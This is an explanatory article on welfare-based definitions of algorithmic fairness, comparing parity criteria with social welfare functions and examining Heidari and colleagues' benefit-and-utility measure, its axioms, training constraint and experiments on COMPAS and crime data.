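# Welfare-Based Definitions of Algorithmic Fairness

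## What does it mean to judge an algorithm's fairness by welfare?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of what makes it fair or unfair to use a predictive model to make decisions about people. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. In June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the software company Workday had to face claims in court that its product had unlawfully screened out applicants for jobs at other companies. The people an algorithm makes predictions or decisions about are called its decision subjects.

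Most formal definitions of algorithmic fairness require some kind of equality among the people an algorithm makes decisions about. Welfare-based definitions instead judge the decisions by how well off they leave those people. For example, a lending rule is fairer if it leaves applicants better off, as measured by their average well-being, the well-being of the worst-off applicant, or some other function of everyone's well-being. The two approaches often favour the same rule. When they favour different rules, it is usually because of something the equality criteria leave out.

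### Criteria that compare people

The simplest equality criterion is statistical parity, or demographic parity, which requires that the same share of people in every group receive a given decision, such as a loan. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds, which also takes account of what applicants would go on to do. It requires a lender to approve the same share of future repayers in every group, and likewise for future defaulters.

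Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay a loan. A lender who could predict perfectly who would repay would make 80 loans in the first group and 50 in the second. This satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity. To restore statistical parity, the lender might make 60 loans in each group, but then at least ten loans in the second group would go to people who default, and at least twenty applicants in the first group who would have repaid would get nothing. Hardt and colleagues criticize statistical parity for this, and because a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

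Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had already made a similar complaint in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and proposed comparing individuals instead of groups. Their criterion, individual fairness, requires that people who are similar for the task at hand be treated similarly. A distance between 0 and 1 expresses how different two applicants are for that task, and their chances of each outcome may differ by no more than that distance. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The criterion takes these distances as given, and Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would usually supply them.

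All three criteria compare people with one another. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) observed that nearly every existing definition also did this, by equalising some benefit across individuals or groups, and that the debate was mostly about which benefit to equalise. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) found that researchers still most often define fairness by a model's predictions, with little attention to how the resulting decisions affect people.

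A bank that refuses every applicant satisfies all three criteria, because the approval rate is zero in every group, among good and bad risks alike, and for any two similar people. Hardt and colleagues and Dwork and colleagues both note that treating everyone identically meets their conditions. In their frameworks, a separate goal, such as the decision maker's interest in accurate or profitable decisions, excludes such useless rules. That goal need not include the applicants' own interest in getting a loan.

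### Utility and social welfare

Judging an algorithm's fairness by welfare requires a measure of utility, a number for how well off a person is with an outcome. Utility differs from the decision itself because the same decision can help one person and harm another. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) use the example of a medical treatment with severe side effects, which benefits a patient who has the disease and hurts one who does not. They therefore assign four utilities, one for each combination of decision and true condition.

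We can do the same for the two groups of borrowers. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a default −2 and a refusal 0. The lender makes 60 loans in each group. The first group repays all of them, but ten in the second group end in default, so the first group gains 60 units and the second gains 50 minus 20, or 30. The first group benefits twice as much even though the approval rates are equal. Wilms and Heitz show that an approval rate is itself an average utility, assuming that a loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0 for everyone. Few people would make that assumption about loans if they had to state it. Utilities can also differ between people with the same prospects. Gupta and colleagues point out that a refusal may harm a qualified applicant more if they have few alternatives.

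A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one score, which is used to rank outcomes. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, apply this to a mortgage lender. A model first estimates each applicant's probability of repaying. The bank can lend each applicant all, part or none of the amount requested, within a fixed total budget. Chen and Hooker define an applicant's utility as the amount lent multiplied by the probability of repayment, and look for the set of loans with the highest welfare score. The choice of function determines how much weight total utility gets and how much its distribution gets.

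Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that maximising a model's accuracy amounts to maximising a social welfare function in which each person gains one unit from a correct prediction and everyone counts equally. This is a rather odd description of loan applicants, since it assumes that a correct refusal benefits an applicant as much as a correct approval. But the argument does show that a bank makes a choice about welfare even when it designs its model without considering welfare.

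### The levelling-down objection

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. A standard of fairness concerned only with equality can count against such a change, because the people who gain may move ahead of the others. This seems a strange result for a standard of fairness.

Philosophers call the reverse case levelling down. Derek Parfit named the objection in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* (1995). He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be an improvement in one way, however it comes about. It would follow that blinding the sighted improves matters in one respect even though the blind gain nothing, which many people find impossible to believe.

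Egalitarians can reply that levelling down makes things worse all things considered, since almost none of them care only about equality and they also want people to be well off. Parfit (2012) did not think this answered the objection, which is that levelling down is not good in any way. On Parfit's view, a moral theory also has to be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. Parfit's lecture describes another position, the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. It compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody stood lower down.

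The egalitarian reply can work only for someone who also values something other than equality. A parity criterion that the bank must satisfy exactly gives no weight to the applicants' level of well-being. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", because the field has come to measure fairness by gaps alone, whether or not anyone intended this. In one of their cases, cancer screening, a developer can equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group that the system used to serve better. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help no one, but not to every loss for an advantaged group, since some make gains possible elsewhere. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that tightening a parity constraint can leave both groups worse off.

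### Four rules for three applicants

A small example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Three people apply to a lender that can adopt one of four decision rules, P, S, Q and R. For each rule, the table lists the three applicants' utilities in order, followed by four ways of summarizing them. One unit of utility is the same amount of benefit for every applicant, unlike a sum of money, which usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one.

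| Rule | Utilities | Average | Product | Minimum | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 6, 10 | 5.67 | 60 | 1 | 9 |
| S | 3, 5, 7 | 5.00 | 105 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 80 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 27 | 3 | 0 |

P is best by the utilitarian standard because it has the highest average welfare. Compared with S, the first applicant loses two units under P, but the other two gain four between them, and the average does not depend on who gains and who loses.

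S has the highest product of utilities. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, whose theory of bargaining it comes from. It responds to proportional changes. Moving from S to P cuts the first applicant's small utility by two thirds, which outweighs the other two applicants' gains of 20 and 43 per cent. A lender who follows maximin chooses the option whose worst-off person is best off, which is Q, with a minimum utility of 4. A lender who requires strict equality will choose R, the only rule that gives all three applicants the same utility.

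All three applicants are better off under Q, where they get 4, 4 and 5, than under R, where they each get 3. A lender who replaced Q with R in the name of fairness would be levelling down. Moving from R to S is also a Pareto improvement, since the first applicant stays at 3 and the other two gain. Among P, Q and S, however, every switch makes at least one applicant worse off. The Pareto criterion can therefore eliminate R, but choosing among the other three requires a social welfare function.

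Raising the minimum and closing the gap can have different effects in real data too, and a lender may lose much less profit from the first than from the second. Gupta and colleagues compared lending rules on a dataset of German credit records, using utilities they specified themselves. When they judged fairness by the utility of the worst-off group, rules with a separate approval threshold for each group could keep about 98 per cent of the lender's highest attainable profit. Removing the entire utility gap between groups pushed profit below 75 per cent of that maximum. These figures depend on one dataset and the chosen utilities, so we can't infer from them how much profit lenders would lose by equalizing utility in general.

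### One family of welfare functions

The average, the product and the minimum look like unrelated formulas, but they belong to one family, the power means. To compute a power mean of positive utilities, raise each utility to a power p, take the average of the results, and then undo the first step by raising that average to the power 1/p:

M(p) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the utilities. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. A lower p therefore means a stronger aversion to inequality.

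In the example, P ranks highest from p = 1 down to just above one half. S then ranks highest until p is about −1.6, and Q does for all lower p. R never ranks highest, however strong the aversion to inequality, because every power mean rises when everybody's utility rises. Even the minimum, which is the limit as p goes to −∞, ranks a world in which everyone has at least 4 above one in which everyone has 3.

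This family is widely used. *Optimal Voting* (2026) applies it to election outcomes, and *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies it to generative AI tools that must choose between answering a user at once and asking for more information. The latter paper labels each function by its degree of inequality aversion, which equals one minus p and is 0 for the sum, 1 for the product and infinite for the minimum. The measure that Heidari and colleagues propose lies between the average and the product. There is also a theoretical argument for using only this family. According to *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026), power means, with weights that can differ between people, are the only welfare functions that satisfy a certain set of classical economic axioms.

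To explain why a high welfare score should count as fairness, and not just as a good result, Heidari and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. In this thought experiment, you choose the rule as if you knew that you would be one of the applicants but not which one. Under P, you would have a one-in-three chance of ending up with a utility of 1. A cautious person might accept a lower average utility to avoid that risk, though how cautious someone behind the veil should be is disputed.

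Anyone who wants to use a definition of this kind needs to know how it works, including what goes into the utilities and how much extra weight the worst-off people receive. They also need to know whether a regulator's minimum level of welfare protects each applicant or only guarantees an average. Critics doubt that anyone can measure utilities or compare them between people. They also point to conflicts with parity between groups and argue that welfare leaves out people's social standing and the reasons behind a decision. These objections may defeat the welfare approach, or they may show where it needs help from other standards.

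## How does Heidari et al.'s welfare measure work?

To score a predictive model, Heidari and colleagues first compare its prediction for each person with that person's true label, which gives a number they call the benefit. They then convert each benefit into a utility and average the utilities. By their measure, a model with a higher average is fairer. They also describe a way to train models so that this average does not fall below a chosen level.

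### Benefits

Let y be a person's true label and ŷ the label that the model predicts. Higher labels are better for the person, as with a salary or the size of a loan. The benefit function b(y, ŷ) expresses how well the prediction treats someone compared with their true label, which Heidari and colleagues take to be the outcome the person deserves. Their main example is

b(y, ŷ) = ŷ − y + 1

Suppose an employee deserves a salary of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model predicts 0.6, the employee's benefit is 1. A prediction of 0.4 lowers the benefit to 0.8, and a prediction of 0.9 raises it to 1.3.

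For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, y is 1 for applicants who would repay and ŷ is 1 for applicants the lender approves. Someone who would have repaid but gets no loan has a benefit of 0. Someone who gets a loan and defaults has a benefit of 2. Everyone else has a benefit of 1, including applicants the lender rightly refuses.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues had already used this formula in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) to measure how unequally an algorithm treats people. They assumed that the labels in the training data are accurate and that people deserve them. They also showed that other benefit functions express other standards of fairness, including statistical parity and equal accuracy.

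Heidari and colleagues specify only the order of the benefit values. A wrongful refusal must have the lowest benefit and a wrongful approval the highest, and a correct refusal cannot have a higher benefit than a correct approval. In an experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, they used 0 for a wrongly unfavourable prediction, 1 for any correct prediction and 1.5 for a wrongly favourable one.

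A benefit therefore measures how well someone is treated relative to what they deserve, which can differ a lot from how well off they end up. In the earlier lending example, a default lowered the borrower's utility by 2. Here the same default has a benefit of 2, the highest possible, which probably doesn't reflect the borrower's interests. A designer could correct for this, since the framework allows the benefit function to use other information about a person.

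### Utilities

Heidari and colleagues convert a benefit into a utility by raising it to a power:

u(b) = b^α, with α between 0 and 1

When α is 0.5, utility is the square root of the benefit. Raising the benefit from 0 to 1 then adds 1 unit of utility, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.41. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses one applicant and wrongly approves another. The applicants' benefits are 0 and 2, the same total as for two correct decisions, but their average utility is 0.71 instead of 1. If α were 1, the average utility would be 1 in both cases.

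Economists use this function to describe attitudes to risk. Someone with an α of 0.5 who faces a coin toss between benefits of 0.5 and 1.5 would accept a guaranteed benefit of 0.93 instead, even though the toss is worth 1 on average. If the stakes were ten times larger, they would accept 9.3. Because the proportion stays the same at every scale, economists call this constant relative risk aversion. Someone with an α of 1 is indifferent to risk, and someone with an α above 1 seeks it. Heidari and colleagues sometimes call α the degree of risk aversion, which is easy to misread because a lower α means more risk aversion.

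The score of a model is the average utility of the n people in the data:

U = [b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α] / n

This average is also the expected utility of someone who is equally likely to turn out to be any of the n people. Heidari and colleagues use this fact to connect the formula to the veil of ignorance.

The thought experiment leads to an average only if the person behind the veil assigns equal chances to every position and maximises expected utility. These assumptions come from the economist John Harsanyi, whom Heidari and colleagues cite along with Rawls. But Rawls thought that people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off position. Heidari and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that everyone has the same α, though their model could allow it to differ between people.

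### Four models for five people

Heidari and colleagues illustrate their proposal with four models, A to D, that make predictions about the same five people. The table gives each person's benefit and the scores at α = 0.5.

| Model | Benefits of the five people | Average benefit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.884 |
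| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

A and B have the same average benefit, but A scores higher because it distributes the benefit equally. C scores higher than D for the same reason. A measure of inequality would rank both pairs the same way.

D scores higher than A, 0.996 to 0.894, although a standard concerned only with equality would favour A, which treats everyone equally. Moving from A to D lowers the first person's utility by 0.011 and raises the utilities of the other four by 0.054, 0.065, 0.154 and 0.246. Someone behind the veil would consider D as good as a certain benefit of 0.992, and A as good as a certain benefit of 0.8.

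Heidari and colleagues call the first person's loss negligible and put it at less than 2 per cent, but a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 is 2.5 per cent. This error does not affect the ranking. Emphasizing that the loss is negligible is still a little misleading, because the ranking does not depend on the loss being small. At α = 0.5, the first person's benefit under D could fall to 0.15 and D would still score higher than A. With α close to 0, it could still fall to about 0.28. Many people who agree that D is better than A in the original example would hesitate if the first person lost four fifths of their benefit.

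With the original numbers, A scores higher than D only if the exponent α drops to about −64, where the score depends almost entirely on whoever is worst off. So D scores higher for every α that Heidari and colleagues consider.

### The axioms

The formula b^α may look arbitrary. Heidari and colleagues support it with axioms from welfare economics, which are conditions that any reasonable ranking of benefit distributions should satisfy. They state four:

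- Monotonicity: if everyone's benefit rises, the score rises.
- Symmetry: the score depends on which benefits people get, and not on who gets them.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people whose benefit is the same under two models make no difference to how those models compare.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's benefit by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

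Monotonicity already excludes pure measures of inequality, which give A and C the same score because both treat everyone equally, even though everyone is better off under C.

Independence of unconcerned agents is a strong condition because it applies however well or badly off the unaffected person is. In the example, the third person has a benefit of 0.8 under both A and B, and A would still have to beat B if that person had 0.1 under both models, or 5 under both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example of a welfare function that violates this condition. It multiplies the lowest well-being by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds them up. One policy gives Able 50 and Baker 100, and another gives them 54 and 90. If a third person, Rick, has 70 either way, the second policy scores higher, by 392 to 390. If Rick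 has 10 either way, the first policy scores higher, by 230 to 228. It seems odd that Rick's well-being should settle a choice that affects only Able and Baker.

The axiom is a formal version of Parfit's point about people high on a mountain. Someone who thinks fairness is essentially comparative will reject it, because for them being refused a loan may be worse when everyone else gets one than when nobody does. The encyclopedia entry mentions the reply that any effect other people have on me will already show up in my own well-being. This reply works less well for the basic form of Heidari and colleagues' benefit function, which depends only on a person's own label and prediction. They acknowledge that people judge decisions partly by comparing themselves with others in similar situations, but their score leaves out such comparisons unless the designer builds them into the benefits.

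Independence of common scale means that it makes no difference whether a model predicts salaries in pounds or in thousands of pounds. But adding a constant to every benefit can change the ranking, so the "+ 1" in the benefit function is more than a convenience.

A continuous welfare function that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and independence of unconcerned agents must be a sum, in which each person contributes an amount that depends only on their own benefit. Independence of common scale then determines the shape of that contribution. By a result known as the Debreu-Gorman theorem, it must be one of the following, up to changes that leave the ranking the same:

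- b^α, if α is above 0
- the logarithm of b, if α is 0
- −b^α, if α is below 0

These functions produce the same rankings as the power means described earlier, with α in place of p. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adds two axioms that single out the power means themselves. One requires that doubling every benefit doubles the score, and the other that the score is 1 when everyone has a benefit of 1. The score is then in the same units as the benefits, which makes it easier to interpret than an average of square roots.

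The four axioms still allow an exponent of 2, which would favour unequal distributions. Heidari and colleagues therefore point to a fifth condition, the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. The score must rise whenever benefit moves from a person with more to a person with less and narrows the gap between them without reversing it. Suppose that under model B the fifth person gives up 0.3, falling from 1.2 to 0.9, and the first person gains it, rising from 0.5 to 0.8. With α = 0.5, the giver loses 0.147 units of utility and the recipient gains 0.187, so the score rises. With α = 1 the gain and the loss cancel out, and with α = 2 the score falls. The principle therefore requires an exponent below 1. Cousins uses a weaker version that only requires that such a transfer not lower the score, so it also allows an exponent of 1.

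The principle allows zero and negative exponents, so the axioms alone do not explain why Heidari and colleagues concentrate on exponents between 0 and 1. One practical reason to do so is that a wrongful refusal can have a benefit of 0, and the logarithm of 0 and negative powers of 0 are undefined. If we define them by taking limits, as Cousins does, a single person with a benefit of 0 makes the power mean 0. Every classifier that wrongly refuses even one applicant would then score 0, however well it treats everyone else.

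The axioms limit α to a range but do not fix its value within that range, and this value determines how much extra weight people with low benefits get.

### Training with a floor on welfare

To train a model, Heidari and colleagues minimise its prediction loss subject to a welfare constraint. Prediction loss is a measure of how far the predictions are from the true labels. The constraint is that average utility must be at least τ, the welfare threshold. In linear regression, the prediction for person i is θ·xᵢ, a weighted sum of facts about that person, and the training problem is to choose the weights θ that

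minimise Σ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² subject to Σ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ + 1)^α ≥ τn

The sum on the left is the squared prediction error. The sum on the right is total utility, which must be at least n times τ.

This method requires a minimum level of welfare, τ, rather than maximising welfare. It selects the most accurate model that meets this minimum and gives no credit for exceeding it. Maximising welfare alone would be useless here because, as Heidari and colleagues point out, a classifier would give everyone the favourable label and a regression model would give everyone the highest value it can predict. Chen and Hooker could sensibly maximise welfare in their mortgage example because the bank had a fixed budget, so a larger loan for one applicant left less for others. Heidari and colleagues' problem has no budget, so only the goal of accuracy keeps predictions down.

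Heidari et al. solve one case exactly, in which a linear model can predict every label perfectly. Perfect predictions would give everyone a benefit of 1 and a utility of 1, so a threshold τ of 1 or less would change nothing. If τ is above 1, the best solution is to raise every prediction by the same amount, τ^(1/α) − 1, which makes average utility exactly τ. With α = 0.5, increasing τ from 1.1 to 1.2 changes this amount from 0.21 to 0.44 and more than quadruples the squared error.

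Fish and Stark's *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) describes welfare-based approaches as maximising the average, the minimum or some other function of utilities, and cites Heidari and colleagues as an example. This description fits the measure, on which a higher score is always fairer, better than it fits the training method. Cousins separates methods that optimise welfare from methods that constrain it, and places Heidari and colleagues in the second group.

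Someone has to choose τ, and the theory gives little guidance. Heidari and colleagues stress that their measure is relative. It can rank models, but no particular score means that a model is perfectly fair. How demanding a threshold is also depends on α. If everyone has the same benefit, reaching a τ of 0.9 requires a benefit of 0.81 when α is 0.5, or about 0.88 when α is 0.8. A regulator would therefore need to specify α along with the threshold.

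The floor also applies to the average, not to each person. Suppose 100 applicants would all repay, and a lender approves 90 of them and refuses 10. The average utility is 0.9 whatever α is, so the lender meets a threshold of 0.9 even though ten people have a benefit of 0. Wrongful approvals can also offset wrongful refusals. With α = 0.5 and the basic benefit function, five wrongful approvals more than make up for two wrongful refusals. Heidari and colleagues call the measure an individual notion of fairness because it needs no information about group membership and adds up the utilities of individuals. One reviewer of their paper was not convinced by this label because the measure allows such trade-offs between people. The label describes the inputs accurately, but it could suggest a guarantee for each individual that the method does not offer.

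### Why convexity matters

Heidari and colleagues designed the constraint to be convex, so if two models both meet the floor, any blend of them does too. Averaging the weights of two linear models puts each prediction halfway between the two original predictions. If the benefit is linear in the prediction, each person's benefit is also halfway between the original two. Because the curve b^α flattens out as b grows, the utility of a halfway benefit is at least as high as the average of the two original utilities. The blend therefore scores at least as high as the average of the two models' scores. For example, blending B and D gives benefits of 0.64, 0.75, 0.86, 1 and 1.25. The average utility is 0.942, slightly above 0.940, the midpoint of their scores.

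Squared error is also convex, which makes the whole training problem much easier. In a convex problem, any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is the best overall, so a search cannot get stuck at one that is better than everything near it but much worse than the best. Standard software can also find the best solution efficiently. If the model is inaccurate, the designer therefore knows that the cause is the floor, the data or the restriction to linear models, rather than a failed search.

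The argument would fail with an exponent above 1, because the utility curve would bend the other way. It can also fail if the benefit is not linear in the prediction, so Heidari and colleagues use only linear benefit functions. For yes-or-no decisions, a designer can still choose all four benefits freely, because each true label has only two possible predictions and a straight line can pass through any two values. The restriction does limit the choice of benefits for predictions such as salaries. The argument does not apply to neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their predictions.

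Classification creates a further problem because average utility moves in jumps, so the constraint is no longer convex. A linear classifier makes a favourable decision if the weighted sum θ·x is positive, and a small change in the weights usually changes no decision but occasionally flips one. To avoid these jumps, Heidari and colleagues replace the decision with θ·x divided by 5, which varies smoothly and, on their data, stays between −1 and 1. They also require the weight vector to have length 1. Otherwise, training could raise the calculated benefit by scaling up all the weights, without changing any decisions.

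This approximation weakens the guarantee. The requirement that the weights have length exactly 1 is also not convex, since the midpoint of two different such vectors is shorter than 1. The guarantee of an efficient and exact solution therefore holds for the regression problem, but not for the classification problem as Heidari and colleagues write it.

The second weakness is that the floor applies to the approximate benefits, not the benefits of the actual decisions. Suppose two people both deserve the favourable label, but one has a weighted sum of 1 and the other has −1. The first gets a favourable decision and a benefit of 1, and the second gets an unfavourable decision and a benefit of 0. In the approximation, their benefits are 0.6 and 0.4. A classifier can meet the floor in the approximation while the average utility of its actual decisions is quite different, so a designer needs to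 calculate that average separately after training.

### Is the measure utilitarian?

Fish and Stark call Heidari and colleagues' approach a kind of utilitarianism. Whether they are right depends on which number represents a person's well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of people's well-being. Prioritarianism, the usual name for Parfit's Priority View, first applies a function to each person's well-being and then sums the results. The function increases more and more slowly as well-being rises, as when a number is raised to a power between 0 and 1.

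If b^α is a person's well-being, the measure is utilitarian because it averages well-being. It favours equal distributions of benefit only because an extra unit of benefit does less for someone who already has a lot. If the benefit b is itself well-being, the measure is prioritarian. An extra unit is then equally good for whoever receives it, but it matters more morally when that person has less.

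Models C and D show the difference. Both have a total benefit of 5, but C scores higher. On the utilitarian reading, the five people have less total well-being under D (4.98 units) than under C (5 units). On the prioritarian reading, total well-being is the same under both models, and D is worse because of how it distributes that total.

Since the ranking is the same either way, prioritarianism and utilitarianism may not really disagree. The philosopher John Broome has raised this doubt about prioritarianism in general, because one can always relabel the transformed numbers as well-being and call the result utilitarian. The reply in the encyclopedia entry is that a measure of well-being should be plausible on its own, not adjusted afterwards to fit a moral ranking. If well-being is measured independently, the two theories can rank outcomes differently.

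Heidari and colleagues do not settle on one reading of their measure. They call b^α utility and derive it from people's attitudes to risk, which suggests the utilitarian reading. But they state their axioms for benefits, and in an early footnote they tell readers to think of welfare, for the time being, as the sum of benefits. This suggests that benefits are what makes people well off.

The veil of ignorance does not settle the matter either. Someone behind the veil might refuse an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of benefit because the loss would reduce their well-being more than the gain would increase it. This explanation fits the Bernoulli premise, a common assumption that a gamble is as good for a person as the average well-being they can expect from it. Alternatively, the gain and loss might be equal in well-being, and the person might refuse because it is reasonable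 to be cautious about well-being itself. Adler and Holtug show in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) that if this kind of caution replaces the Bernoulli premise in Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, and the other assumptions stay the same, the argument supports prioritarianism instead.

The reading affects how a designer should choose α. On the utilitarian reading, α describes how much good an extra unit of benefit does for people at different levels of benefit, so evidence about their lives could show that a designer had set it too high or too low. On the prioritarian reading, α represents a moral judgement about how much priority the worse off should have, which no survey of decision subjects could establish. Both considerations can also apply at once. Someone who thinks that well-being is the square root of benefit, and who also gives priority to people with low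 well-being by taking the square root again, should use an α of 0.25.

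## Does a floor on average welfare limit inequality?

Heidari and colleagues claim that a lower bound on average welfare often limits inequality in people's benefits as well, and they call their training method the "first computationally feasible mechanism for bounding individual-level inequality". They support this with a theorem about models with the same average benefit and with experiments on two datasets. Inequality fell in both experiments, but much of the fall probably came from treating nearly everyone more favourably.

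### The Atkinson index

Heidari and colleagues measure inequality with an index that the British economist Tony Atkinson published in 1970. It is based on the equally distributed equivalent, which is the benefit that would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. In the earlier example, model B gives five people benefits that range from 0.5 to 1.2 and average 0.8. With α = 0.5, a benefit of 0.782 for everyone would produce the same average utility. The index is the proportional gap between these two numbers:

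Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent ÷ average benefit)

The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. For model B it is 0.023, so equalizing the benefits would be worth giving up 2.3 per cent of the total benefit.

| Model | Average benefit | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.782 | 0.023 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 |
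| D | 1.00 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

The index depends on its user's aversion to inequality, which here is 1 − α. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, illustrates this aversion with Atkinson's leaky bucket. Suppose you take a dollar from one person to give to someone with half the income, and some of the money leaks out on the way. The transfer is worthwhile if at least 50 cents arrive when the aversion is 1, or at least 87 cents when it is 0.2. Heidari and colleagues used 0.2 (α = 0.8) when they compared five trained models, so that comparison gave only slight priority to people with low benefits.

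### When averages differ

Heidari and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that, of two models with the same average benefit, the one with higher welfare has the lower Atkinson index, and vice versa. This is because, when the averages are equal, the indices can differ only if the equally distributed equivalents differ, and the equally distributed equivalent rises and falls with average utility. A and B illustrate this, as do C and D.

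The proposition does not cover models with different averages. Cousins rearranges the definition of the index in a way that shows why:

equally distributed equivalent = average benefit × (1 − Atkinson index)

A model can therefore meet a welfare floor by distributing benefits more equally or by raising the average. Suppose a regulator requires an average utility of at least 0.95, with α = 0.5. Model D passes and model A fails, even though A treats everyone equally and D doesn't. Creedy gives a similar example for incomes, in which average income has to rise by 7.1 per cent to compensate for an increase in the index from 0.25 to 0.30. Creedy's own figure of 6.67 per cent is an approximation that works for small changes.

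Heidari and colleagues presented their work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In the abstract they first submitted, they claimed "theoretical" evidence for the link with inequality, and a reviewer asked what this evidence was. In the later abstract, they claim a "heuristic justification" instead, which is a fair description of Proposition 2.

If benefits cannot exceed some maximum, a floor on average utility also limits the Atkinson index, though Heidari and colleagues do not mention this. With a maximum benefit of 1.5, α = 0.5 and a floor of 0.9, the index can be at most 0.27, which happens when about 73 per cent of people get the maximum and everyone else gets nothing. This is a weak limit on inequality, because it allows more than a quarter of the population to get nothing.

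### The 2018 experiments

Heidari and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. The first was COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to study a tool for predicting reoffending. It contained 5,278 records of African-American and white defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. Not reoffending is the favourable label and counts as positive, so a false negative is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they do not. A false negative had a benefit of 0 on the scale described earlier, where the maximum was 1.5.

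The second dataset, Communities and Crime, covered 1,994 American communities. The task was to predict each community's rate of violent crime, rescaled so that higher values were better. Benefits ranged from 0 to 2. In this experiment, "individual" fairness meant fairness between communities.

Heidari and colleagues first trained five models on COMPAS without a welfare floor. Average utility and the Atkinson index ranked them in the same order. They explain this by Proposition 2, since the average benefits were similar: 0.97 for logistic regression, 0.96 for a neural network and for AdaBoost, and 0.89 for a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. But the difference between 0.97 and 0.89 is not that small. Logistic regression would have had higher welfare than the decision tree unless its Atkinson index was about eight percentage points higher. A better test would have included a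 model with both a higher average benefit and more inequality than another, because the two measures can rank such a pair differently.

Training models with progressively higher floors on average welfare steadily reduced the Atkinson index on both datasets, and the index fell faster when α was lower. Accuracy also fell, especially with higher floors and lower values of α.

On COMPAS, the gaps between African-American and white defendants in false negative and false positive rates shrank as the floor rose, and the false negative gap eventually reached zero. The model's weights also changed. Being male initially counted against a defendant but counted in his favour at higher floors, which Heidari and colleagues interpret as a way of giving men high benefits too.

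These results are less encouraging for equality when the floor is very high, because the classifier then gives almost everyone the favourable prediction. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants would reoffend. A classifier that gets 70 of them right, with 15 false positives and 15 false negatives, has an Atkinson index of 0.16 at α = 0.5. If it predicts that nobody will reoffend, the index falls to 0.01, because no one has a benefit of 0 any more. The error rates are then equal in every group, but the classifier no longer distinguishes between defendants.

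On the crime data, Heidari and colleagues compared communities where most residents were white with communities where most were not. As the floor rose, the gap in average underprediction fell to zero, and the gap in average overprediction fell but did not reach zero. The difference between the groups' average predictions fell at first and then rose again.

### Raising every prediction

Proposition 4, the exact solution for perfectly predictable labels, explains why the difference returned. A floor above 1 adds the same amount to every prediction (for example, 0.21 when α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1).

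Suppose the average label is 0.7 in one group of communities and 0.4 in another. The model predicts these averages correctly without the floor, but adding the floor raises its predictions to 0.91 and 0.61, which are too favourable. The gap between the two predictions is still 0.3. Every community's benefit rises from 1 to 1.21, so inequality, as measured by the Atkinson index, stays at 0.

An equal increase is best because squared error penalizes large errors disproportionately. Raising one prediction by 0.42 adds twice as much squared error as raising two by 0.21 each. The single larger increase also produces less utility, because extra benefit is worth less to someone who already has more. Real models are not perfect, but Heidari and colleagues found that high floors worked mainly in this way on the crime data too.

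Raising every community's benefit by the same amount can lower the Atkinson index without narrowing the gaps between communities. If two communities have benefits of 0.5 and 1.5, the index is 0.067 at α = 0.5. Adding 0.5 to both gives 1 and 2, and the index drops to 0.029, although the gap is still 1. This effect probably explains at least part of the fall in measured inequality on the crime data.

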